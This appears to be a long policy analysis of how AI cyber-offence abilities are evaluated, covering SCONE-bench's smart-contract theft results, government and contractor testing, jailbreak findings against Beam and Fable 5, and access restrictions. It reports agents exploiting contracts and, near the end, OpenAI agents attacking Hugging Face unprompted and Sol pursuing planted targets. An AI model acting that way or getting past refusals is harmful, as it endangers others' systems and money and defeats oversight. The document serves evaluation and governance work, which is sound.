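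None of these practices is compulsory across the industry. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposed working with developers on shared technical practices that could later become formal standards, but said AISI was not seeking to impose requirements.

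## Evaluations carried out by fellows and trainees

Trainees build some of the tests that developers use. Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian led work on SCONE-bench, the cryptocurrency-theft test in Epoch AI's index, during a fellowship.

### The programmes

Anthropic started its Fellows Program in 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It listed tests of dangerous capabilities among the research areas and wanted every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. Anthropic says more than 200 people have since taken part and over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship.

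The programme now has a four-month security track. Anthropic pays fellows in the United States $3,850 a week and allows about $15,000 a month for computing, so each fellow costs roughly $125,000, excluding benefits and mentors' time. Possible mentors include Nicholas Carlini, Newton Cheng and Keane Lucas, who also worked on Anthropic's own tests of Mythos Preview. Fellows mostly use models that anyone can download or pay to use, and the company expects them to produce a public result, such as a paper.

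MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is an independent non-profit with mentors from many organisations. MATS says these include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* also lists AISI, METR and RAND. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, write a research plan midway through and present their work at the end. About 80% of those who apply for an extension of six to 12 months receive one. MATS's *Systems Security* describes a track mostly about protecting the computers AI runs on, rather than testing models for cyber misuse.

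OpenAI (2026) is running a pilot fellowship whose priorities include "high-severity misuse domains". Its first fellows finish in February 2027. Staff from Google DeepMind and AISI mentor fellows at Pivotal, a London programme that Harvard's careers service advertised in *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Computing | Expected result |
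|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, security track | Four months | $3,850 a week in the US | About $15,000 a month | Public output, such as a paper |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $1,600 a week, plus housing and meals | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks | Research plan and presentation |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly five months | Monthly stipend | Credits for OpenAI's models | Paper, benchmark or dataset |
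| Pivotal, early 2026 | Nine weeks | £6,000–£8,000 in total | Supported | Research project |

### How SCONE-bench works

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions, and moves cryptocurrency according to rules in its code. A flaw in the code can let an attacker withdraw other people's money directly. In November 2025, for example, an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies.

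In *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025) chose smart contracts because the loss is easy to measure in dollars. A researcher can run the attack on a private copy of the blockchain and count the money taken. To estimate the loss from a browser flaw, a researcher has to guess how many people an attacker would reach and how much damage each would suffer.

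The benchmark consists of 405 contracts from the public collection DefiHackLabs that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Xiao and colleagues left out thefts that relied on tricking people or stealing their keys. Three AI models judged which incidents to include, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed.

In each attempt, the agent has an hour to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. It can read the contract's source code, but nobody tells it where the flaw is. It succeeds if its balance grows by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. The testers convert its gains into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack.

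The agent starts with a million units of the currency, worth billions of dollars if the currency is Ether. Real attackers can sometimes borrow large sums very briefly, but a few of the simulated thefts may still have needed more money than a thief could raise.

### Results on past attacks

Ten models each had eight attempts at every contract. Together they exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Because these results combine up to 80 attempts per contract, any single model's success rate is probably lower. The newer models may also have seen some of the real attacks in training, since most of those attacks took place before their training data ended.

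Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers exploited after 1 March 2025, the cut-off they used for most of the models. Claude Opus 4.5 had more recent training data, so they counted only its results on the 20 contracts exploited after 1 June. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of the 34, or 56%, for a maximum of $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of its 20, worth $3.7 million. (The copy of the abstract published by MATS gives March as the cut-off for all three models. That date would have let in three months of attacks that Opus 4.5 could have read about.)

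Two contracts made up 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 were worth about $370,000 in total, or $22,000 each on average.

The more valuable of the two contracts shows both the strength and the weakness of scoring in dollars. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from it, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by using the same flaw against more targets. A pass-or-fail test would have given them equal credit. But if Opus 4.5 had missed this contract, its total would have fallen from $3.7 million to about $200,000, while its success rate would have dropped only from 65% to 60%.

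This makes the most striking trend in the results fragile. Xiao and colleagues found that the best models' takings had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, from about $5,000 to $4.6 million. Much of that growth must come from models first managing to exploit the two richest contracts. The researchers also found that how much an attacker could take from a contract depended on how much money it held, and had almost no relationship to how complex it was. A small improvement in a model's skill can therefore greatly increase its takings.

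Xiao and colleagues also concluded that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 by themselves, which is a broader claim than their evidence supports. The 56% figure combines the successes of three models, with eight attempts each, on one collection of incidents. The researchers had removed the kinds of theft an agent couldn't attempt from that collection.

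### Looking for new flaws

All 405 contracts in the benchmark had a useful flaw, but a thief would also have to search many contracts without one, so the results could not show whether the search would be profitable. To find out, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. They had picked these from about 9.4 million contracts launched between April and October 2025, keeping only those with public code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available to trade. They tested exploits only in simulation, not on a live blockchain.

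With one attempt per contract, both models found two previously unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, which gives the following results:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per contract searched | $3,476 ÷ 2,849 | $1.22 |
| Cost per flaw found | $3,476 ÷ 2 | $1,738 |
| Revenue per flaw | $3,694 ÷ 2 | $1,847 |
| Profit per flaw | $1,847 − $1,738 | $109 |

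The entire search therefore made a profit of $218, about 6% of its cost. This figure excludes the researchers' time, and a real thief would also have to compete with other thieves.

Two flaws are too few to show that such a search is reliably profitable. If searches of this size found two flaws on average, with the number varying by chance, about 41% of them would find one or none. Even the more valuable flaw, worth about $2,500 at the time, would not have covered the cost of the search by itself. But it could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available, so an earlier search could have made a large profit.

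Costs were also falling quickly. Xiao and colleagues report that the text a model had to process for each successful exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models, although a chart caption in the same article gives 65.8%. If even the smaller saving applied to the whole search, the cost would fall to about $1,200 and the profit would rise to about $2,500. The experiment is good evidence that automated theft was already close to breaking even in October 2025, but only weak evidence that it was profitable.

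After finding the first flaw, the researchers wrote to the contract's developers, using contact details in the source code, but got no reply. They then began working with SEAL, a group of cryptocurrency security specialists, to recover the money. Before they finished, an anonymous hacker with good intentions recovered all of it and returned it to its owners.

In the second case, the researchers found no way to contact the developer. Four days after the agent discovered the flaw, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000.

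### Newer models and a second benchmark

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues, including Xiao, ran an updated version of SCONE-bench with 12 exploits reported after 1 January 2026, later than the training data of any model they tested. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

The $35 million can't be compared with the $4.6 million from December because the contracts are different. Because Mythos Preview had a perfect success rate on these 12 contracts, testers can't use them to tell whether a later model is better at finding flaws, although a later model might still take more money from each one. Testers can replace old contracts as attackers rob new ones, which is an advantage over many other benchmarks.

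Cheng and colleagues calculated that takings had doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. At that rate, $35 million would become about $5 trillion in a year. That is far more than the total value held in this kind of financial application, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put at tens of billions of dollars in *CyberChainBench*. The doubling time describes only a few models on a few contracts, so it is not a sound basis for a forecast.

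Huang and colleagues, at Ohio State University and the University of Washington, built their own benchmark from 541 incidents in the same public collection. They object that SCONE-bench doesn't test whether agents can detect or patch flaws. The objection is only partly fair for detection, because an agent has to find a flaw before it can steal anything. But a failed attempt doesn't show whether the agent missed the flaw or couldn't exploit it.

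Their results show how much the choice of score can matter. On 200 contracts, they measured the share of the real attacker's profit that each agent took, capped at 100% per contract. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equal by this measure, averaging 43.7% and 43.3%, but GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million and GPT-5.4 took $25.3 million. A few very large thefts can produce such a gap. In the full collection, a single $513 million attack accounts for nearly half of all the money stolen. The benchmark reports both measures, which makes its results harder to misread.

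The cheaper models are also a concern. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at a cost of 37 cents per contract, compared with $2.39 per contract for GPT-5.5. Huang and colleagues had told the agents which part of the code was faulty, so the low price does not include the cost of finding the fault.

### Releasing SCONE-bench

Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that their benchmark was dual use. They decided to release it because thieves already have strong financial reasons to build similar tools, and developers could use the benchmark's agent to check a contract before launching it.

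The second reason is strongest before launch. Owners could replace the code after launch in only 153 of the 541 contracts that Huang and colleagues studied. Even where a fix was possible, agents were much worse at defence than attack. GPT-5.5 produced a working patch for only 23.4% of the 94 contracts where the researchers could test patches. A developer who finds a flaw in a running contract may therefore have no better option than moving the money out.

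In December 2025, Xiao and colleagues published the set of contracts and promised the full harness "in the coming weeks". The harness is the software that sets up each simulated blockchain, runs the agent and checks the result. Cheng and colleagues announced its release on 22 May 2026, nearly six months after the original article, and gave no reason for the delay.

If the delay was meant to keep the tool from attackers, it probably achieved little after February, when OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released EVMbench, another test of attacks on smart contracts. Its tasks and harness are free to download, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits*.

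The delay also made the results harder to check, because other researchers couldn't repeat the test under exactly the same conditions until the harness came out. Anthropic had supported the fellows and published their work, which ranked an Anthropic model first and a rival's model below it, but there is no sign that the ranking was wrong.

### Reviewing fellows' work before publication

There appears to be no public rule on who must review a fellow's cyber research before release. Anthropic's advertisement for its security track, OpenAI's announcement and MATS's description of its security track cover mentoring or expected results, but none mentions such a review. The programmes may deal with it in private agreements. OpenAI does have a sharing and publication policy, which it asks applicants for its separate research credits to read before applying.

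Biosecurity fellows have clearer instructions. MATS expects fellows on its biosecurity track to agree on "a publication and disclosure framework" with the programme early on and to work within it. Fourth Eon, a company that mentors them, requires fellows to sign an agreement covering confidentiality and pre-publication review for dual-use risks, which it describes as common practice in the field.

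A fellow who builds an agent that can steal money also produces dual-use results, so cyber programmes could reasonably adopt a similar rule. A fellow's mentor probably provides some review. Carlini, an experienced security researcher, co-authored the SCONE-bench article. But a mentor who is also an author has a stake in publishing, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone else had the power to stop or delay the release.

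### Access to models

Because fellows mostly work with public models, their results usually come too late to influence the release of the models they test. OpenAI's fellows also have no access to its internal systems. Fellows can design a good test, but they depend on the developer's staff to run it on non-public models, where the results matter most. SCONE-bench, for example, became more useful for release decisions once Anthropic's staff could run it on the restricted Mythos Preview.

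Researchers outside these programmes can apply for $1,000 in credits, or more in rare cases, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*. A security fellow gets about 60 times as much over four months, and the GPT-5 search of 2,849 contracts cost more than three times the $1,000 grant. The programme does not cover unreleased models or exempt researchers from the company's usage policy, so Anthropic may restrict an account whose tests look like misuse.

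Anthropic employees can also request an exemption for researchers they already work closely with. This is convenient for fellows, but it means a critic with no contacts at the company may find it harder to test its models than someone the company supports.

Anthropic now has a separate scheme for security professionals, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Individual researchers can apply only for the lowest level, which covers defensive work such as confirming that a flaw is real. Only organisations can apply for permission to develop exploits. An independent researcher who tried to repeat SCONE-bench on Anthropic's newest models would therefore probably run into refusals, unless a university or company applied on their behalf. OpenAI also vets applicants for its equivalent scheme, and its *Trusted Access for Cyber* states that "Approval is not automatic."

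Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In that situation, a fellowship is valuable for its contacts as well as its money.

### Independence and the pressure to publish

Fellows choose from projects that Anthropic's mentors propose, and the company wants the work to match its research priorities. This helps inexperienced researchers avoid spending four months on an unimportant question. It also makes fellows less likely to study some questions, such as whether the company's own safeguards or access decisions are any good. Such work is still possible, and one fellow developed a method of blocking new jailbreaks that Anthropic later used in its safeguards, although the company would be more comfortable with a project that improves a safeguard than with one showing that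 it doesn't work.

Many fellows also hope for a job. Anthropic says that over 35% of past fellows later joined it full-time, and it reports in its current advertisement for the security track that 25% to 50% received offers, depending on the cohort. This route into a job is a real benefit, because experienced cyber evaluators are scarce and the fellowship doesn't require a doctorate or earlier work in machine learning. But the prospect of a job also gives fellows a reason not to embarrass a possible employer. MATS fellows depend somewhat less on any one lab, because MATS pays them itself and offers mentors from many organisations, though a fellow whose mentor works at a lab may still want to work there.

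Fellows are also expected to produce a public result, but four months is a short time to build a benchmark, test it, contact the owners of any flawed software and wait for them to respond. A fellow who finds something too dangerous to publish could finish with nothing to show the next employer. Everyone involved also benefits more from striking results. On its recruitment page, Anthropic tells applicants that fellows' agents "identified 4.6M USD in blockchain smart contract vulnerabilities". It does not mention that attackers had already exploited all of those contracts or that two of them held nearly all of the value.

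The original article contains both facts, so the fellows themselves did not hide them. Programmes could ease the pressure on future fellows by counting a confidential report as a finished project and by extending the fellowship when a software maker needs more time to fix a flaw.

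## Checks by government institutes and contracted evaluators

Fellows rarely see a model before its release, so outside checks on unreleased models come mostly from government institutes and specialist companies. Britain's AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the company Irregular do much of the published cyber testing.

### Terms of access

AISI cannot require labs to provide their models. Stan (2026) explains in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that leading labs have voluntarily let it test models before release. CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, also relies on voluntary agreements. It announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google,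 Microsoft and xAI*.

CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes tests before and after release, some of them in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

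| | AISI | CAISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary agreements | Arrangements with individual developers |
| Timing | Usually before release | Before and after release | Before release, in Beam's case |
| Safeguards | Often off | Often reduced or removed | Off for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Who pays | British government | US government | Not disclosed |
| Who publishes | AISI, for some results | CAISI, for some results | Irregular or the developer |

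None of the three appears to have a public minimum testing period. A short testing period would limit what evaluators can find. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's hardest range took almost two days, so an evaluator with a week would have little time to discover a set-up error and start again.

All three publish reports under their own names, but any terms that let a developer delay or edit those reports are not public. NIST gave the total number of CAISI's evaluations but not how many were published. CAISI has published several assessments of Chinese models. In one, it found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

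### When a government stops the test

Voluntary access can end quickly. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026) noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) bases its claims about the model's cyber abilities on the company's internal tests. It also cites outside testing by METR, but that testing covered automated AI research rather than cyber abilities.

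Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A US official told Politico that the companies were American and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The request became public just after the release of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report described in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

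The request's stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, which is reasonable for a model that can find zero-days. But it left AISI's access to new models dependent on a foreign government as well as on the companies. It is hard to assess whether the American tests could substitute for AISI's. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

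### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Evaluators need less cooperation from developers to test open-weight models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July. They called it preliminary and ran only some of their cyber tests, because of how the model was hosted.

The evaluators used the exploit benchmark ExploitBench and The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated company network. NIST gives the results alongside those of the strongest American models and GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

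| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Much higher |
| Flaws exploited to full code execution | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench reflects partial progress, since it did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws. That does not prove it never could, because a model with a 5% chance on each flaw would still fail all 41 about 12% of the time. But chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between zero successes and 20.

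The network results are less precise. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 40% for its success rate, by the same Wilson method as the earlier results for this network. If Kimi K3 and the model that succeeded six times were equally capable, their seven successes would be split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time by chance. Kimi K3 is also well behind on the average number of steps, which includes the failed attempts.

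#### A score that depends on one benchmark

The evaluators also rated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on a scale, using a method similar to the one behind Epoch AI's index. Each extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance.

Kimi K3's position has a wider confidence interval because it came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions came from more tasks covering several kinds of cyber work. All 41 of the software flaws ExploitBench uses are in one browser engine, V8. A model that was unusually bad at attacking V8 would get a low overall score even if it was good at breaking into websites or moving through a network.

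The confidence interval may not fully account for that possibility. Such intervals mainly reflect the uncertainty from having few tasks, and they depend on those tasks being representative of the broader ability. Testing Kimi K3 on 41 more V8 flaws would narrow the interval without showing anything about its other skills. The network test helps somewhat, because it required different skills and the models ranked in the same order.

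Before the weights came out, AISI said it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same single-skill tasks and networks it had used for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A result from those tests would deserve more confidence than the preliminary score.

### Ability is not the same as availability

The evaluators switched off the public versions' safeguards for the American models in the comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. The tests therefore measured what each model could do, which is the right way to find out how far Chinese open-weight models trail American ones.

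These comparisons don't show which model would be most useful to a criminal. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, point out that the closed models were not tested "as ordinarily served". Safeguards could even reverse the ranking. In a hypothetical case, a closed model completes an attack 70% of the time with its safeguards off, but the safeguards stop 95% of attempts. An ordinary user would then succeed 3.5% of the time, less often than with an open model that succeeds 10% of the time and rarely refuses.

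Real users can retry after a refusal, and some approved customers get weaker safeguards, so the true figure for a closed model lies between the two extremes. To find it, evaluators would also have to test the public version with people trying to get past its refusals.

For Kimi K3 the two measurements are nearly the same. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot AI later released the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore run the model privately, train away any remaining refusals, and give it a better scaffold than the evaluators did. The July results measure what Kimi K3 could do that month, and people with the weights may since have improved on it.

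### How Reflection AI used Irregular

A smaller developer may lack the staff to write good hacking tests. Reflection AI relied on Irregular when it released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026.

Reflection AI tested Beam on 50 private challenges that Irregular had written. Forty tested single skills, and ten, from a collection called CyScenarioBench, required a long attack with several stages. Beam worked alone and could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge. It solved nine of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert one. Reflection AI says Beam solved the second-highest number of hard challenges among the models compared, but no model solved more than six of the 14.

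The company concluded that Beam "reliably handles routine, well-scoped exploitation". But a success rate of 64% (nine out of 14) is not very reliable, and most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges. Beam was weak on the easy challenges and relatively strong on the hard ones. This odd pattern could be due to chance, since the set was so small, or to something in the set-up that held the model back.

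Reflection AI tested Beam with Mirror, its own general-purpose scaffold, which it had not adapted for cyber work. It acknowledges that a stronger scaffold could raise the score materially. It also lists skills the challenges don't test, including keeping access to a network, finding new flaws at scale and attacking hardened real systems. But it argues that Beam fell so far short on the harder challenges that neither limitation changes the overall conclusion.

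Second, Irregular tested Beam itself. Its average success rate on single tasks ranged from 43% to 60%, depending on the category, and it completed none of the long scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved seven of 11 such scenarios at least once. Irregular judged that Beam could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks and, in the form tested, did not materially change the threat.

The second test supports the Limited rating that Reflection AI gave Beam, but it is not entirely independent of the first. Irregular wrote the challenges for both tests, so a weakness in the way it designs challenges would affect both. Reflection AI also doesn't say which scaffold Irregular used. If it was Mirror, the second test does little to show whether a better scaffold would have changed the result.

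The words "in its tested form" are especially important for an open-weight model like Beam, because anyone who downloads it can try to undo its safeguards by retraining it. Reflection AI had removed exploit collections and malware from Beam's training data and trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests, but the company describes no cyber test of a version retrained to undo these measures.

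Another contractor, Gray Swan, showed that the refusals could be bypassed even without retraining the model. Its automated attacker made up to 200 attempts at each of 100 harmful or dual-use cyber scenarios. Individual attempts rarely worked, but in most scenarios at least one succeeded.

### A checklist for outside evaluations

The table applies six questions to three of the evaluations above.

| Question | Kimi K3, by AISI and CAISI | GPT-5.6 Sol, by Irregular | Beam, by Irregular |
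|---|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model? | The hosted model, before the weights came out | A version without its deployment safeguards | Beam "in its tested form" |
| How much effort could it use? | 100 million tokens per network attempt | Best of several scaffolds on real systems; no budget given | Not stated |
| Were safeguards on? | On for Kimi K3, off for US models | Off | Not stated |
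| How many attempts? | Ten on the network | More than one; number not given | Not stated |
| Any conflicts of interest? | CAISI also promotes US industry | Payment not disclosed | Reflection AI calls Irregular a "vendor" |
| Who was free to publish? | The two governments published it | Irregular published it; terms unknown | Reflection AI published a summary |

A model can look much more capable when it is given several attempts at each task. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol solved seven of 11 long scenarios (64%) at least once, but its average success rate was 28%.

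Even scores from the same evaluator can be hard to compare across reports. Irregular originally reported that Sol averaged 98% on network attacks and 56% on evading detection. In its later assessment of GPT-6 Astra, it gave Sol 94% and 51%. A change in the challenges or settings could explain the difference. Astra scored 52% on evading detection, slightly above Sol's later score and slightly below its earlier one.

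### Are invited evaluators independent?

Critics can reasonably object that evaluators who depend on developers for money or access have a reason to go easy on them. A contractor that embarrasses a developer may lose its next contract, and a government institute that does so may not be invited to test the next model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

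Irregular answers that cooperation makes deeper testing possible, and it thanks OpenAI for a commitment to testing that was "reflected in the depth of evaluation we were able to conduct". This is at least partly right. Without OpenAI's help, Irregular would have tested a public model that refused many of its requests, and it would have learned much less about what the model could do.

Irregular can also cite its fixed, verifiable goals, which leave little room for lenient grading. But a friendly evaluator could still influence the choice of challenges, the budget and the description of the results.

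The published findings don't clearly favor the developer. Irregular reported that Sol was only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 and cost about as much or slightly more per success on real systems, which is poor advertising for a new model. It also reported that Sol could find and exploit serious zero-days in phones and databases, which is awkward for a company trying to show that its release is safe. However, readers see only the published evaluations and can't tell whether less favorable ones exist.

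Government institutes don't need the developers' money, but CAISI's other duties give it an interest in finding that a Chinese model is behind. Its director, Chris Fall, calls "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists among the agency's duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

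The Kimi K3 assessment has some protection against this bias. A British institute shared responsibility for it, ExploitBench is public, and other researchers can now download Kimi K3 and repeat its tests. They can't repeat the tests of the American models, because the developers don't give the public versions without safeguards.

The objection is therefore a much better reason to ask what is missing than to reject a published score. Developers and evaluators could address it by agreeing before a test that the evaluator may publish any result, and by removing only details that would help an attacker. They could also publish the terms of their agreement, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did. Irregular's report on Sol and Reflection AI's account of the Beam test contain no comparable statement.

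## Deciding who gets access to a model

After testing the model, the developer has to decide who may use it. The developer can release the model to everyone, release it with filters that block dangerous requests, give only vetted users access, or keep it inside the company. The choice depends on what the model could do with its safeguards off and on how well those safeguards hold when people try to get past them.

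Anthropic and OpenAI have both ended up combining two of these options, though by different routes. The public gets a filtered version of each company's strongest model, and vetted security workers get one that refuses less.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

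Anthropic's evidence was mostly the thousands of serious zero-days the model had found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone unnoticed for 16 years in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times.

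Anthropic withheld the model because the safeguards weren't ready. It said it first had to build protections that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less risky Opus model. In a 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. On 2 June it extended access to 150 more organisations, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) mentions a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access.

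### A filtered version and a restricted one

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its filters sent high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered Glasswing participants Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly the company went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. The launch came 18 days after the May statement. Anthropic justified the change by reporting that its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. That testing took weeks, so it was probably under way when Anthropic published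 the May statement. The company expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, so it also monitored use of the model and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without any request going to Opus, though it accepted that the filters would block some harmless work. The share could be much lower for security workers. If they accounted for 5% of sessions and the filters interrupted every one of those sessions, the overall figure would still be 95%.

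Anthropic used the same arrangement for its next models. In September, it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no way to check users' nationality in real time, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman explain.

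The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. After reviewing a demonstration, Anthropic called the problem minor because the technique had revealed only a few simple, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if every company had to recall models over such narrow weaknesses, nearly all new releases would stop. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

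In late June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some trusted US organisations. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models, and said it would start restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). Riegler and colleagues report that researchers at CAISI, the US testing centre, had examined the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also had to meet conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity.

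Most of the public account of the dispute comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to play the problem down. CAISI's verdict only partly supports the company. Thomas and colleagues report that the controls ended after Anthropic added safeguards, so CAISI may have tested a better-protected version than the one that worried the government.

Riegler and colleagues think the two sides were really disagreeing about measurement, because there was no agreed way to measure how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that ability is, and how easily attackers could discover and use the method. A jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool gives an equivalent result with similar effort. The June finding, as Anthropic described it, would probably have scored 0,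 so governments have a reason to want independent experts to help set the scale before governments rely on it.

### Astra's classification and release

OpenAI's decision about Astra took less than four weeks. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the model, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the conclusion to expert assessments and to internal tests from the previous few days, but gives no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and promised tests by government agencies and safety organisations.

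On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and published its evidence. This included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench and its results on newer browser flaws, but the evidence that most closely matched the threshold's wording came from expert-led tests. In those tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that ran commands on the computer running it. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary account to full control.

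In the same post, OpenAI argued that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It relied on Astra's higher refusal rate, on filters and on stricter treatment of suspicious accounts to guard against human attackers. It also had to consider attacks that the model might start by itself, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. To test for these, it gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in that incident, and placed tempting targets in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. This result is weaker evidence about how Astra would behave in an unfamiliar situation, because the test closely resembles an incident that OpenAI had spent the summer trying to prevent from recurring.

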